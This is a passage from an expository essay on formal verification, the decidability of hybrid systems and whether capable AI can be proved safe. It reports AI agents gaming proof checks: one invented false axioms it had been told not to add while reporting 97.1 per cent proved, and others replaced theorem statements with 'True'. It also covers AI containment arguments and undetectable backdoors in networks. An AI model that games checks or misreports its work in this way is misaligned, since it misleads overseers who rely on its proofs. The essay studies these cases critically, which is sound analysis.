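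The 123 libraries come closer to that, since their developers had tested them but mostly had not designed them to be proved correct. They show that at least some existing software can be verified after the fact. However, never crashing is a much weaker requirement than correctness. An image decoder that turned every photograph black would meet it. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs, in a model of Linux. Programs with several threads running at once and sharing memory are harder to verify because their steps can interleave in an enormous number of ways.

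The amount of proof implied by Schneier's estimate for Linux and Windows no longer sounds absurd. At 23 lines of proof per line of code, 50 million lines of code would need about 1.15 billion lines of proof, only about six times as many as Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. The calculation is crude, because a large system may need more proof per line than a small one.

There is no specification of everything Linux or Windows should do, and no version of either that meets one. One reader told Schneier it was pointless to ask whether we can prove Windows free of bugs, because "We've already proven that it isn't". However easy proofs become to produce, a program that violates its specification can't be proved correct until someone repairs it, as Claude did with some of the libraries.

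### Specifications written by AI

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The proof checker will reject any invalid proof, and the model will have to try again. This is right as long as the model can change only the proof. If it can also write definitions, axioms or theorem statements, it can produce a valid proof of the wrong thing.

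This happened in an early version of the system that verified curve25519-dalek. The instructions told the AI not to add axioms, and it reported proving 97.1 per cent of the library. An audit then found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the AI had invented, and 10 of those axioms were false for some inputs. One amounted to claiming that any string of bytes correctly encodes any point on the curve. Sun and colleagues then added an automatic check that rejects new axioms. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements without inventing axioms, for $45.

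Something similar happened when AI agents translated CompCert into Lean. They replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove, and the translated files still compiled. Other agents found the problem by comparing the translation with the original, before anyone spent time on the proofs.

Both cases had a reliable reference for comparison, either human-written contracts or an existing compiler with its theorems. A new system has no such reference, so people have to judge the specification themselves.

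Anyone relying on the proofs from Google DeepMind's project has to trust about 26,000 lines of security specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions, which is a lot to read. AI models helped write the security specifications, but human experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The researchers also put two old bugs back into separate copies of the program, and the system proved that both copies were insecure. This is a useful test because a specification that was too weak would have let the bugs through, but it can catch only the kinds of mistake that someone thinks to try.

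There is some evidence that AI finds fewer bugs when it has to work out for itself what a program is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program should have followed. Claude Mythos 5 tried to prove informally that the code was correct, looking for places where the proof failed. It found all 21 bugs when the researchers gave it the rule, but only 8 when it had to infer the rule from the code. When it reviewed the code in the ordinary way, it found 20 with the rule and 11 without.

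Models are improving at this. In ordinary code review without the rule, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, although some of the newer models remembered several of the older bugs from training. But even a better model cannot infer a rule from code that doesn't contain enough information to show what its owner wanted.

People who work in verification have started to adjust to this. Tolmach and Klaus say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. Keles says in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have proved. When proofs took years, he argues, readers could assume that experts had not spent the time on a trivial property. They can no longer assume this now that AI can produce proofs in bulk.

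According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may get a false sense of security. In the water tank example, suppose a programmer mistypes the controller's limit, so the pump stops at a reading of 105 litres instead of 95. An AI system that derives the specification from the code might write that the level must stay below 107 litres. It could then prove this with the same three steps as before, and every proof checker would accept the result. To notice the mistake, someone has to read the specification and know that the tank holds only 100 litres.

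## Whether mathematical models of physical systems can be decided

Safety is decidable for a computer with fixed memory because an algorithm can list all its configurations. A water level can take infinitely many values, so an algorithm that decides whether a tank is safe can't check them one by one. For some kinds of model, no algorithm can decide safety.

### Clocks, tanks and the boundary of decidability

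Computer scientists usually model a hybrid system, such as the tank with its controller, as a hybrid automaton. It has a finite number of modes, and each mode limits how fast the variables change. The automaton can jump to another mode under stated conditions, and a jump may reset some of the variables. The tank has two modes, "pump on" and "pump off", and two variables, the level and a clock that times the one-second interval between readings. The level can rise by at most 2 litres a second when the pump is on and cannot rise when it is off. The main question is reachability, which here means whether any run of the automaton takes the level to 100 litres.

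In a timed automaton, all the variables are clocks that run at the same speed. A jump can depend on how a clock compares with a fixed number, and it can reset clocks to zero. Alur and Dill (1994) proved in *A theory of timed automata* that reachability is decidable for these automata. Suppose two clocks read 0.3 and 0.7 seconds, and the automaton compares clocks only with whole seconds. What can happen next depends only on how many whole seconds each clock shows and which clock will reach its next whole second first. Readings of 0.2 and 0.9 therefore allow the same jumps in the same order. Once a clock has passed the largest number the automaton compares it with, its exact reading no longer matters.

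The infinitely many readings thus fall into finitely many groups, called regions. In one of Alur and Dill's examples, the automaton compares one of its two clocks with numbers up to 2 and the other with numbers up to 1, which gives 28 regions. An algorithm can search the regions as a model checker searches states. The problem is PSPACE-complete, like verifying finite-state programs.

Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, extended this result to variables whose rates are known only within limits, such as a clock that may run slightly fast or slow. Their algorithm needs two conditions:

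1. The variables are independent, so the automaton never compares one with another.
2. Whenever the limits on a variable's rate change, the automaton resets that variable.

Automata that meet these conditions are called initialized rectangular automata. They are useful in practice. For example, a tool called HyTech verified a communication protocol for Philips audio equipment, which can be modeled with such automata. But Henzinger and colleagues proved that dropping either condition makes reachability undecidable. Even adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause without being reset, to a timed automaton makes reachability undecidable.

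The tank breaks the second condition because switching the pump changes the limits on how fast the water level can rise or fall, without making the level jump to a new value. The tank therefore belongs to a class of automata for which no general algorithm exists. The three-step proof still shows that this particular tank is safe.

### How a stopwatch can store a number

The undecidability proof uses five clocks and a stopwatch to simulate a machine with two counters. The machine can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or check whether it is zero. Two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts.

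Henzinger and colleagues store a counter value of n as a clock reading of 2^(1−n) seconds. The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 become readings of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Time passes in rounds of four seconds, and a clock that reaches 4 goes back to zero, so each clock has the same reading at the start of every round unless something changes it. Lowering a counter from 3 to 2 means doubling a reading of 0.25, which takes three rounds:

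1. When the clock reaches 4, the automaton sets both the clock and the stopwatch to zero. This happens a quarter of a second before the round ends, so both then read 0.25.
2. The stopwatch pauses at 0.25 until the clock reaches 4 again. It then runs for the last quarter of a second and reaches 0.5.
3. When the stopwatch reaches 4, the automaton sets both to zero. This happens half a second before the round ends, so both then read 0.5.

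To raise a counter, the automaton has to halve a reading. It guesses the answer, doubles the guess by the same method, and continues only if the result equals the old reading. Wrong guesses don't affect reachability, which requires only that some run reach the target. One mode represents the halted machine, and the automaton can reach that mode exactly when the machine halts.

No reading exceeds 4 seconds. The automaton has unlimited memory only because its readings can be as small as necessary. To tell a counter value of 100 from 101, it must detect a difference of less than 10^−30 seconds between two readings. In that time, light travels less than a millionth of the width of a proton.

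A time limit does not always make reachability decidable. According to *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012), reachability within a fixed time is decidable for rectangular automata whose variables never decrease, but undecidable if the variables can decrease. It can be undecidable because an automaton may make any number of jumps in a short time. The tank's controller, however, acts only once a second, so an algorithm can calculate the possible levels after each of the about 60 decisions it makes in a minute.

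### Undecidability in physics itself

Some equations of physics lead to undecidable questions even when the system has no controller. In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving in a suitable three-dimensional field of force can simulate any Turing machine. No algorithm can therefore answer every question about such a particle's distant future, even if its starting position is known exactly. This differs from chaos, where prediction is hard because small errors in the starting position grow.

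Moore suggested that billiards could also compute in three dimensions, but he doubted that two would be enough. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) proves that two are enough. In its construction, a single ball carries out a computation on a flat table with fixed walls. The digits of the ball's position as it enters a corridor encode the contents of a Turing machine's tape. Curved walls stretch or shrink the position by a factor of three, which moves the machine's head along the tape. Another wall consists of tiny slanted segments that send the ball left or right, depending on the symbol under the head. On one such table, no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether the ball's path will ever repeat.

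The ball has to be a point, and the walls have to be exact at every scale. Suppose the ball enters through an opening one metre wide. When the head is seven cells from where it started, the segments that read the tape are about 10^−11 metres wide, a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom.

Miranda and Ramos argue that the result may matter for real mechanics because slightly soft walls behave more like ideal ones as they become steeper. However, this approximation holds over finite periods, while the halting problem is about unlimited time, so it does not follow that any table with soft walls has undecidable behaviour.

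Mathematicians have also designed fluid flows that can compute. *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2020) describes a steady flow without friction that can simulate any Turing machine. Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025) did the same for fluids with friction in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*. Both flows fill curved three-dimensional spaces, not ordinary space. Dyhr and colleagues also had to change how distance is defined in their space, usually by a large amount, for the flow to obey the equations. Their result shows what the equations allow in specially designed spaces, and nobody could reproduce the flow in a real tank of fluid.

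The best-known undecidable problem in quantum physics depends on the system being infinite. A material's spectral gap is the difference in energy between its lowest-energy state and the next one, and it affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite flat lattice of particles that interact with their neighbours, whether the lattice has a gap, even when given the interactions. They designed interactions that make the lattice's lowest-energy state contain a record of a Turing machine's run, and whether there is a gap depends on whether the machine halts.

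In principle, one can calculate the energies of a finite lattice. But a lattice may seem to have no gap at every size calculated so far and then develop one at a larger size. As with busy beaver numbers, no computable formula gives a size that is always large enough to settle the question.

### How common is this behaviour?

People designed all of these systems to compute. In *The computational capacity of the Logistic family*, Rojas and Yampolsky (2026) asked how often a system that nobody designed to compute would do so. They studied the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with ax(1 − x), where a is a fixed number between 0 and 4. They started at one half, recorded whether each later value was below one half, and asked whether a given pattern ever appears.

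For some exact values of a, these questions are as hard as the halting problem, but the probability of choosing one of those values at random is zero. For almost every value, an algorithm that can look up the digits of a answers all the questions in polynomial time. The algorithm may differ between values of a, so the theorem does not provide one method for all of them. It also covers only one simple family of systems.

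### When small errors restore decidability

In the late 1990s, several researchers suspected that undecidability in hybrid systems came from assuming infinite precision. Martin Fränzle, in *Analysis of hybrid systems*, gave a method for proving that a system is safe. The method fails only if the system's safety depends on a complete absence of noise, and he considered such cases of no practical interest.

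Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, proved more generally that reachability is decidable for several kinds of robust systems. They let the state move by up to ε in any direction at each step. A system is robust if, whenever it can reach a state for every positive ε, it can also reach that state when ε is zero.

If the variables have fixed bounds, an algorithm can run two searches in parallel. The first looks for an exact run that reaches the forbidden state. The second divides the space into small boxes and finds every box the system could enter if small errors were allowed. If this does not rule out the forbidden state, the second search repeats with smaller boxes and a smaller error. In a robust system, one of the two searches must succeed, because a state that is unreachable without errors remains unreachable when the errors are small enough.

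The algorithm is guaranteed to finish only if the system is robust, and the theorem gives no general way to check whether it is. Asarin and Bouajjani's results imply that whether a system can reach a state under every positive error, however small, is undecidable in general.

The water tank is safe, and the proof is easy, but the tank is not robust because even the smallest steady inflow would eventually flood it if nobody drew water. Fränzle's method could therefore fail on this tank, for a reason that matters in practice. An overflow pipe would solve the problem.

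Errors can accumulate in the same way between two clocks that run at almost the same speed. *Noisy Turing Machines* credits Anuj Puri with the first study of infinitesimal errors in computational models, in which he solved the reachability problem for timed automata with such errors.

Robustness also limits the memory needed to decide reachability. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) considers systems in which errors of 2^−q do not change whether one state can reach another, where q is some polynomial in the length of the input. Reachability is then PSPACE-complete for suitable systems in a bounded space. The algorithm may have to search exponentially many boxes, but it needs only about q digits for each coordinate of a box, so the problem is much like verifying a finite-state program.

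Not every kind of error restores decidability. Hybrid automata remain undecidable even if one counts only runs surrounded by similar runs that also succeed. Computation can also survive errors when space is unlimited, because a machine can store its counters as whole numbers instead of ever smaller fractions and correct any small error by rounding. Rojas and Yampolsky cite work by Daniel Graça and Ning Zhong showing that quite simple equations can simulate Turing machines in this robust way if their variables have no upper limit.

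In 2012 Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas showed that, for some simple systems without noise, no algorithm can compute the share of time the system spends in each region in the long run. Adding a small random disturbance at every step makes these shares efficiently computable, because the noise gradually erases the information that a computation would need to store.

Their result is about averages, but the tank's owner wants to know whether the tank will ever overflow. If the noise is occasionally large enough to cause an overflow, the tank will almost certainly overflow eventually. The owner then needs to know how long that is likely to take.

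### Safe, or within δ of unsafe

Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke avoided the need to know in advance whether a system is robust. In their method, also from 2012, an engineer chooses a positive number δ, and the algorithm returns one of two answers:

- "Safe" means that the model, exactly as written, cannot reach a forbidden state.
- "δ-unsafe" means that the model could reach a forbidden state if one relaxed its numerical conditions by δ.

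If a model is safe but would become unsafe under the relaxed conditions, both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either. It therefore never has to determine whether two real numbers are exactly equal, which no algorithm can always do.

The method requires fixed bounds on every variable and, for hybrid systems, limits on the time and the number of jumps. Within those limits, the model can include sines, exponentials and the solutions of many differential equations. Without δ, questions about such models are undecidable in general.

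Suppose δ is 0.1 litres and, for simplicity, the algorithm relaxes only the tank's limit, from 100 litres to 99.9. With an exact sensor and a pump that responds immediately, the level stays below 97, so the algorithm must return "safe". With a 1-litre sensor error and a two-second delay, the level in the model can reach 100, so it must return "δ-unsafe". If the delay is only one second, the level can get arbitrarily close to 100 without reaching it, and the algorithm may return either result.

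An engineer who gets the answer "δ-unsafe" in this last case might search for an overflow that cannot happen in the model. But if an extra tenth of a litre could make the tank overflow, it needs a larger margin anyway. If the real errors are much smaller than δ, the engineer can try again with a smaller δ. Longer runs may also need a smaller δ, because small errors can add up.

### What Platzer's theorem says

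André Platzer developed a logic for writing proofs about hybrid systems, and the ACAS X researchers used a prover based on it. In 2008 he proved that the logic is complete relative to differential equations, which means that every true statement it can express about hybrid systems has a proof if the proof may use any true statement about differential equations as an axiom.

Combining a program with a physical process therefore does not create a new kind of difficulty. A device that answered every question about differential equations would also let us answer every question about hybrid systems. In 2012 Platzer proved a similar theorem with discrete programs in place of differential equations, so the continuous part is no harder in principle than the discrete part.

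No algorithm can do what this device does. A weight on an ideal spring passes its resting position at equal intervals, so its equation can be used to define the whole numbers. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem then implies that no list of axioms that a computer can generate is enough to prove every true statement about differential equations. The word "complete" in Platzer's theorem therefore does not mean that a computer can prove every true safety claim.

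Checking a proposed invariant can be much easier. In 2011 Jiang Liu, Naijun Zhan and Hengjun Zhao proved that the check is decidable when polynomials describe both the motion and the invariant. In 2018 Platzer and Yong Kiam Tan showed that the logic can prove every correct invariant of this kind and disprove every incorrect one. The algorithm can still be very slow, and a person or a program must first propose an invariant.

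### How large a model can the tools handle?

Even when a problem is decidable, the computation required can rise steeply with the number of variables. Alur and Dill's upper limit on the number of regions is about 10^23 for a timed automaton with ten clocks, each compared with numbers up to 10. Practical tools process large groups of regions together instead of listing each one. In *Reachability in timed automata*, Srivathsan (2022) notes that theory gives no hope of an efficient algorithm for every case, but that three decades of research have produced tools fit for industrial use.

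For other hybrid systems, most tools calculate an overapproximation of the states the system can reach. They work best on linear systems, in which the effect of two disturbances together is the sum of their separate effects, so a tool can follow each disturbance separately and add the results. Such tools have handled models with hundreds of continuous variables.

In 2019 Stanley Bak, Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor Johnson analysed a linear system with a billion variables. This extreme case had a helpful structure, in which most variables affected only a few others, the starting states varied in only a few ways, and the safety condition concerned only a few combinations of variables. The method also checked the system only at particular moments, not between them.

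Nonlinear systems are much harder. Researchers often compare these tools on models with fewer than ten variables, and a well-known larger model, of a four-rotor drone, has 12. A tool may have to divide the possible values into small boxes to get an accurate result. Dividing the range of each of 12 variables into ten parts gives a trillion boxes, and every further variable multiplies the number by ten. Using larger boxes takes less time but causes more false alarms.

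Hybrid systems with many parts also suffer from state explosion. Fränzle's lecture slides, *Automated Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2010), use the example of cars on a road. The number of continuous variables grows in proportion to the number of cars, but the number of combinations of modes grows exponentially.

An electricity grid can have thousands of variables that interact nonlinearly, far more than these tools can usually handle at once. Engineers who want a guarantee for a whole grid have to find an invariant, replace parts of the grid with simpler conservative models, or verify one part at a time under assumptions about the others.

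## Whether very capable AI systems can be among the provable ones

Defenders of verification answer the impossibility theorems by saying that engineers can choose a system that has a proof. In 2012 Mark Waser, who wrote about machine ethics, challenged Yudkowsky by arguing that a system can have unbounded learning or provability, but never both. If he was right, engineers could not make this choice for the most capable AI systems, because none of them would be provable.

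Whether he is right depends on the specification. The tank controller's final step blocks the pump unless the reading is below 95. That step works even if the program that decides when to pump never stops learning, so a controller can learn without limit and still have a proof. But nobody can prove in this way that the program will keep the electricity bill low, because that depends on what it learns.

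The claim that an AI system can never be both very capable and provably correct is therefore false for specifications that a fixed check can enforce. It is more plausible for specifications that depend on the system's own judgement, and several papers have tried to prove something like it.

### A machine that can run any program

The best-known attempt is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). They define a superintelligent machine as one that takes the state of the world as its input, acts on the world according to its program's output, and can simulate any other program. Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program and harms people once that program finishes, just as the tank controller floods the tank when a simulated program finishes.

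This shows that no algorithm can predict harm for every program. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run HaltHarm like any other program. They also reject verifying only a restricted class of programs, because they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change cannot be restricted in that way.

A machine that can run any program is itself one particular program, so CSER's reply that engineers study particular programs is not quite enough here. If the machine runs whatever program its input contains, and that program can do harm, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the machine will do harm. CSER's stronger point is that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose their calculations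 for a reason, and CSER expects a superintelligence would likewise run programs that are likely to finish and to help with its task.

Showing that a program is likely to finish does not prove that it will, however, and AI agents now write and run new programs all the time. Forbidding unfamiliar programs would remove one of their most useful abilities. A better reply is that a machine can safely run any program that cannot reach anything dangerous. A web browser runs code from strangers without first working out what the code will do. Its designers instead need to verify the barrier between that code and the user's files. HaltHarm is dangerous only because no such barrier blocks its harmful step.

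Alfonseca and colleagues also ask more of containment than safety requires. Their control strategy must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. The theorem does not rule out a strategy that stops every harmful run and some harmless ones. They conclude that the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate, but this is true only if false alarms count as errors.

They further claim that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on what a program computes, while intelligence probably also depends on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to give each of the same answers, people would have thought it less intelligent. Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not prove superintelligence undecidable, though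 it may be undecidable for other reasons. The objection does not affect the result about harm, because the HaltHarm argument does not use Rice's theorem.

### Building systems from proved parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, assume that we already have a "judge", a function that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. No algorithm can determine, for every AI model, whether the judge would accept all its outputs. They acknowledge that this restates Rice's theorem. Their own contribution is a proposal to avoid the problem by building systems only from a finite set of models and operations that have proofs. This gives infinitely many systems, all provably aligned.

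The weak point is the assumption that the operations preserve alignment. If one safe driver would swerve left around an obstacle and another would swerve right, a system that averaged their steering would drive straight into the obstacle. Each way of combining parts therefore needs its own proof that it preserves alignment, and nobody has yet supplied a set of proven operations that could produce a very capable AI.

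Melo and colleagues also describe a simpler construction that works for any model that always finishes. The judge checks each output, and if the output fails the check, the system returns a fixed substitute that the judge accepts. The tank's final step is such a judge, with "pump off" as the substitute. The method needs a correct judge and a substitute that is acceptable in every situation.

The guarantee covers one output at a time, but an AI agent feeds its outputs back into itself, possibly forever. Melo and colleagues would therefore make every agent stop after a limited number of steps, which they say makes its other properties decidable. Decidability also requires a limit on the length of the inputs. For example, a program could read a number n, run a second program for n steps, and misbehave only if the second program has finished by then. The first program halts on every input, but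 deciding whether it ever misbehaves means deciding whether the second program ever halts, which is the halting problem. With both limits there are finitely many cases, though there may still be too many to check. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 steps as an example of a tractable limit, which would take one computer about 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

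*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) contains the formal result closest to Waser's challenge. It treats self-modification as a rule that turns a program into its successor. The theorem is that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether applying the rule leaves the program's safety unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita describes this as "Rice's Theorem applied one level up", concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety, and argues that such a system is no longer general.

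The theorem applies only if the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Engineers can choose a rule that never does this, such as one that accepts a new version only if it comes with a proof of safety. The theorem also assumes that the rule treats two programs the same way if they compute the same thing. A system that improves itself by editing its own code often breaks this assumption, because the edits depend on how the code is written.

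Even where the theorem applies, the conclusion about lasting certificates does not follow, because the theorem is about all the programs to which someone might apply the rule, and the tank's owner cares about only one sequence of them. The learning pump controller can change what it computes every day, forever, and one proof about the final step still covers every version.

A system that can also replace its checker faces a difficulty that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. Before approving a successor that will act on whatever it proves, the system has to establish that the successor's proofs will be right. By Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Giving each successor weaker axioms than the last gets around this, but it cannot go on indefinitely if every version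 must do useful work. Keeping one fixed checker outside the system avoids the problem, but the system can then never improve the checker.

Gumbau Mezquita also responds to Melo and colleagues' restriction to finite machines that halt. Safety is decidable for any one finite structure, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. So no general method can show, for every system that is safe on hardware of every possible size, that it is safe. This adds to Rice's theorem because it holds even though each structure is finite. But it is again a result about all statements, and a particular statement may have an easy proof. The proof about the tank, for example, does not depend on how much memory the controller has.

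The paper also argues that any supervisor able to verify a general AI must itself be a general AI, so it will need a supervisor too, and so on without end. A proof checker is an exception because it can be far simpler than the system the proof is about.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that proof-carrying code and isolation can work, with some loss of generality, speed or exactness. The remaining disagreement is partly about what "general" means. An AI that changed itself only when it had a proof that the change was safe would miss improvements that are safe but hard to prove safe. It could still learn a great deal of science, and many people would call it general.

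### Can an AI be accurate, trusted and as good as people?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved a different kind of theorem. They define their three terms strictly:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

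They show that no system can have all three properties. Let A be an AI that examines programs and sometimes reports that a program halts on every input. One can write a program G that takes a program P, together with a text that is supposed to be the record of A examining P:

1. If the text is not a genuine record of A at work, or does not end with the verdict that P always halts, G stops.
2. Otherwise, G runs P on this same pair of inputs and returns something different from what P returns.

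If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has found that P always halts. But A can never report that G always halts. If it did, someone could give G its own text and the record of A's verdict, and G would have to return something different from its own output, so A must abstain. People who trust A can follow this argument and conclude that G always halts, solving a problem that A cannot.

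Rice's theorem implies that every sound verifier misses some cases, while this construction gives a specific case that each system misses, with a short proof that people can follow. The argument still applies even though real computers are finite. For any number of steps N, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that provably does not halt within N steps, but A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly N steps itself.

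The definition of human-level reasoning is the weakest part, since a single missed problem is enough to fail it. People fail similar tests. Anyone who trusts Ann never to say anything false can conclude that the sentence "Ann will never assert this sentence" is true, but Ann cannot assert it without making it false. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley used an example like this in 1962 against J. R. Lucas, who had argued from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines. Panigrahy and Sharan give the people in their theorem only one advantage over A, the extra premise that A is accurate, and do not claim that people reason better in general.

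The theorem rules out a single trusted AI that can verify everything people can, including programs built out of the AI itself. It does not show that a very capable AI cannot be proved safe, because a system that abstains on G has made no mistake.

### Arguments from complexity and information

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims to give five independent proofs that safe and highly capable AI is impossible. The verification proof shows that deciding whether an AI is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, by a reduction from deciding whether a formula is true for every choice of values. The same kind of result holds for ordinary programs without loops.

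Yao says that the result also holds if we tolerate some errors, but the theorem requires the tolerance to be smaller than the lowest possible error rate above zero. For a system with 60-bit inputs, that rate is one in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion. Yao expects society to demand a tolerance of one in a billion, which is far looser. About three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets it, as long as the inputs in use resemble those in the tests.

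Yao answers the objection that worst cases may be rare in practice by saying that a capable AI will search for them. This confuses worst-case inputs with worst-case systems. An AI might well search for the input on which its safeguards fail, but a proof covers every input. The complexity result is about the system that is hardest to verify, and engineers do not have to build that system.

Another of the five proofs concludes that safe neural networks have measure zero, which means that a randomly chosen network would almost never be safe. The proof relies on small changes that turn a safe network into an unsafe one. But the tank's controller can be a network with a single neuron, which runs the pump whenever 95 minus the reading is positive. With an exact sensor, the controller is also safe with any number up to 98 in place of 95, so small changes do not make it unsafe. In Yao's own experiment,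 a small but nonzero share of random policies, 0.372 per cent of 50,000, stayed under a hazard limit of 1 per cent.

Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asks whether an AI can check that it has understood its instructions. In Young's model, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints rule out some combinations. In Young's example, "helpful" may mean giving users what they ask for or serving their best interests, and "honest" may mean avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting mistakes. An AI that has to correct mistakes cannot always give users what they ask for. Adding "privacy" as a third term gives eight combinations, five of which satisfy the constraints.

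Deciding whether any combination of meanings works is NP-complete, because it is satisfiability with "terms" and "meanings" in place of variables and values. Young infers that an AI that answers quickly cannot have checked its interpretation completely. This does not follow for any particular set of instructions, which may be an easy case. An AI could also work out a consistent interpretation once and reuse it. The model takes the possible meanings and constraints as given, but deciding what they are is the harder problem.

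Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, bases the argument on information content rather than computing time. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a random text has high complexity. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin published a proof that any given sound system of axioms has a complexity limit, and that the system cannot prove that any particular text exceeds it. Hasan extends this to the statement that a text both exceeds a given complexity and records an AI's output that complies with a policy, and shows that above some limit this combined statement cannot be proved either.

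Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all the compliant outputs above a given complexity. But a verifier only has to prove that an output complies, not how complex it is. For example, a list of a million random pump readings may be impossible to compress, but a checker can test in a fraction of a second whether every reading is below 95, as a policy might require. Hasan also recommends attaching a proof to each output. This is sensible advice, but it would be impossible to follow if the conclusion were right, because the outputs that couldn't be certified would have no proofs to attach.

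### What verifiers can do with a trained network

None of these papers depends on how current AI systems work. Most of these systems are neural networks, and a trained network is a fixed list of numbers. If its inputs have limited length and its arithmetic has limited precision, the network is a finite object and its properties are decidable, so the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to decide them.

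A common type of network uses ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A typical question is whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that this question is NP-complete. A "yes" answer is easy to check because, once we know which neurons output zero, the rest of the network is linear and quick to solve. The problem is hard because neurons can encode a logical formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes x + y − 1 gives "x and y", while 1 − x gives "not x". In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired some flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single layer.

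Katz and colleagues tried their method on neural networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, and each neuron can be active or inactive, so there are about 10^90 possible patterns. The method could prove properties of the networks without checking every pattern. For example, it could prove that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network always gives a low score to a certain piece of advice.

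Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to verify because their inputs vary in length. Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Lange showed in 2024 that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer of a kind theorists often study, whether some input makes it give a particular answer. Their proof allows inputs of any length and unlimited precision. With fixed-width arithmetic the problem becomes decidable, but some versions still provably take exponential time. Real models also limit the length of their inputs, so the number of possible inputs is finite, but it is far too large to check them one by one. A model with 100,000 possible tokens (pieces of words) and room for 1,000 has about 10^5000 possible inputs.

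The networks in the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, ranged in size from the small ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The vision transformers in that round had fewer than 100,000 parameters. The largest openly published language models have about a trillion, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

The properties are also narrow. Many require a classifier to give the same answer when every pixel of one picture changes slightly. A proof of this covers an enormous number of similar pictures but does not cover a different photograph. Some properties concern a tiny network that recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. Those proofs cover small changes to the numbers that represent a sentence, but not the language model that produced the numbers.

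Verifiers can be wrong. Xingjian Zhou and colleagues found bugs in leading tools by hiding counterexamples in networks. Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that rounding is also a problem if the proof treats the network's numbers as exact.

Engineers can sometimes choose a design that makes the proof easier. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter had a network classify many noisy copies of a picture and took a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the picture can alter the result. This works for a network of any size, because the proof does not depend on the network's internal structure. The method gave a correct answer, guaranteed against small changes, for 49 per cent of a standard set of photographs. The guarantee is statistical, since it depends on a sample of noisy copies, and it again covers only small changes to a picture.

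Someone can also deliberately make a network hard to verify. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor, a secret way of changing the network's answers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody could find it by testing the network. For some kinds of network, they showed that even a buyer who could read every parameter would not detect it. Worst-case hardness is a practical problem for such networks. The buyer can refuse any network without a proof, but at present that would rule out every large language model.

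### Leaving the network unproved

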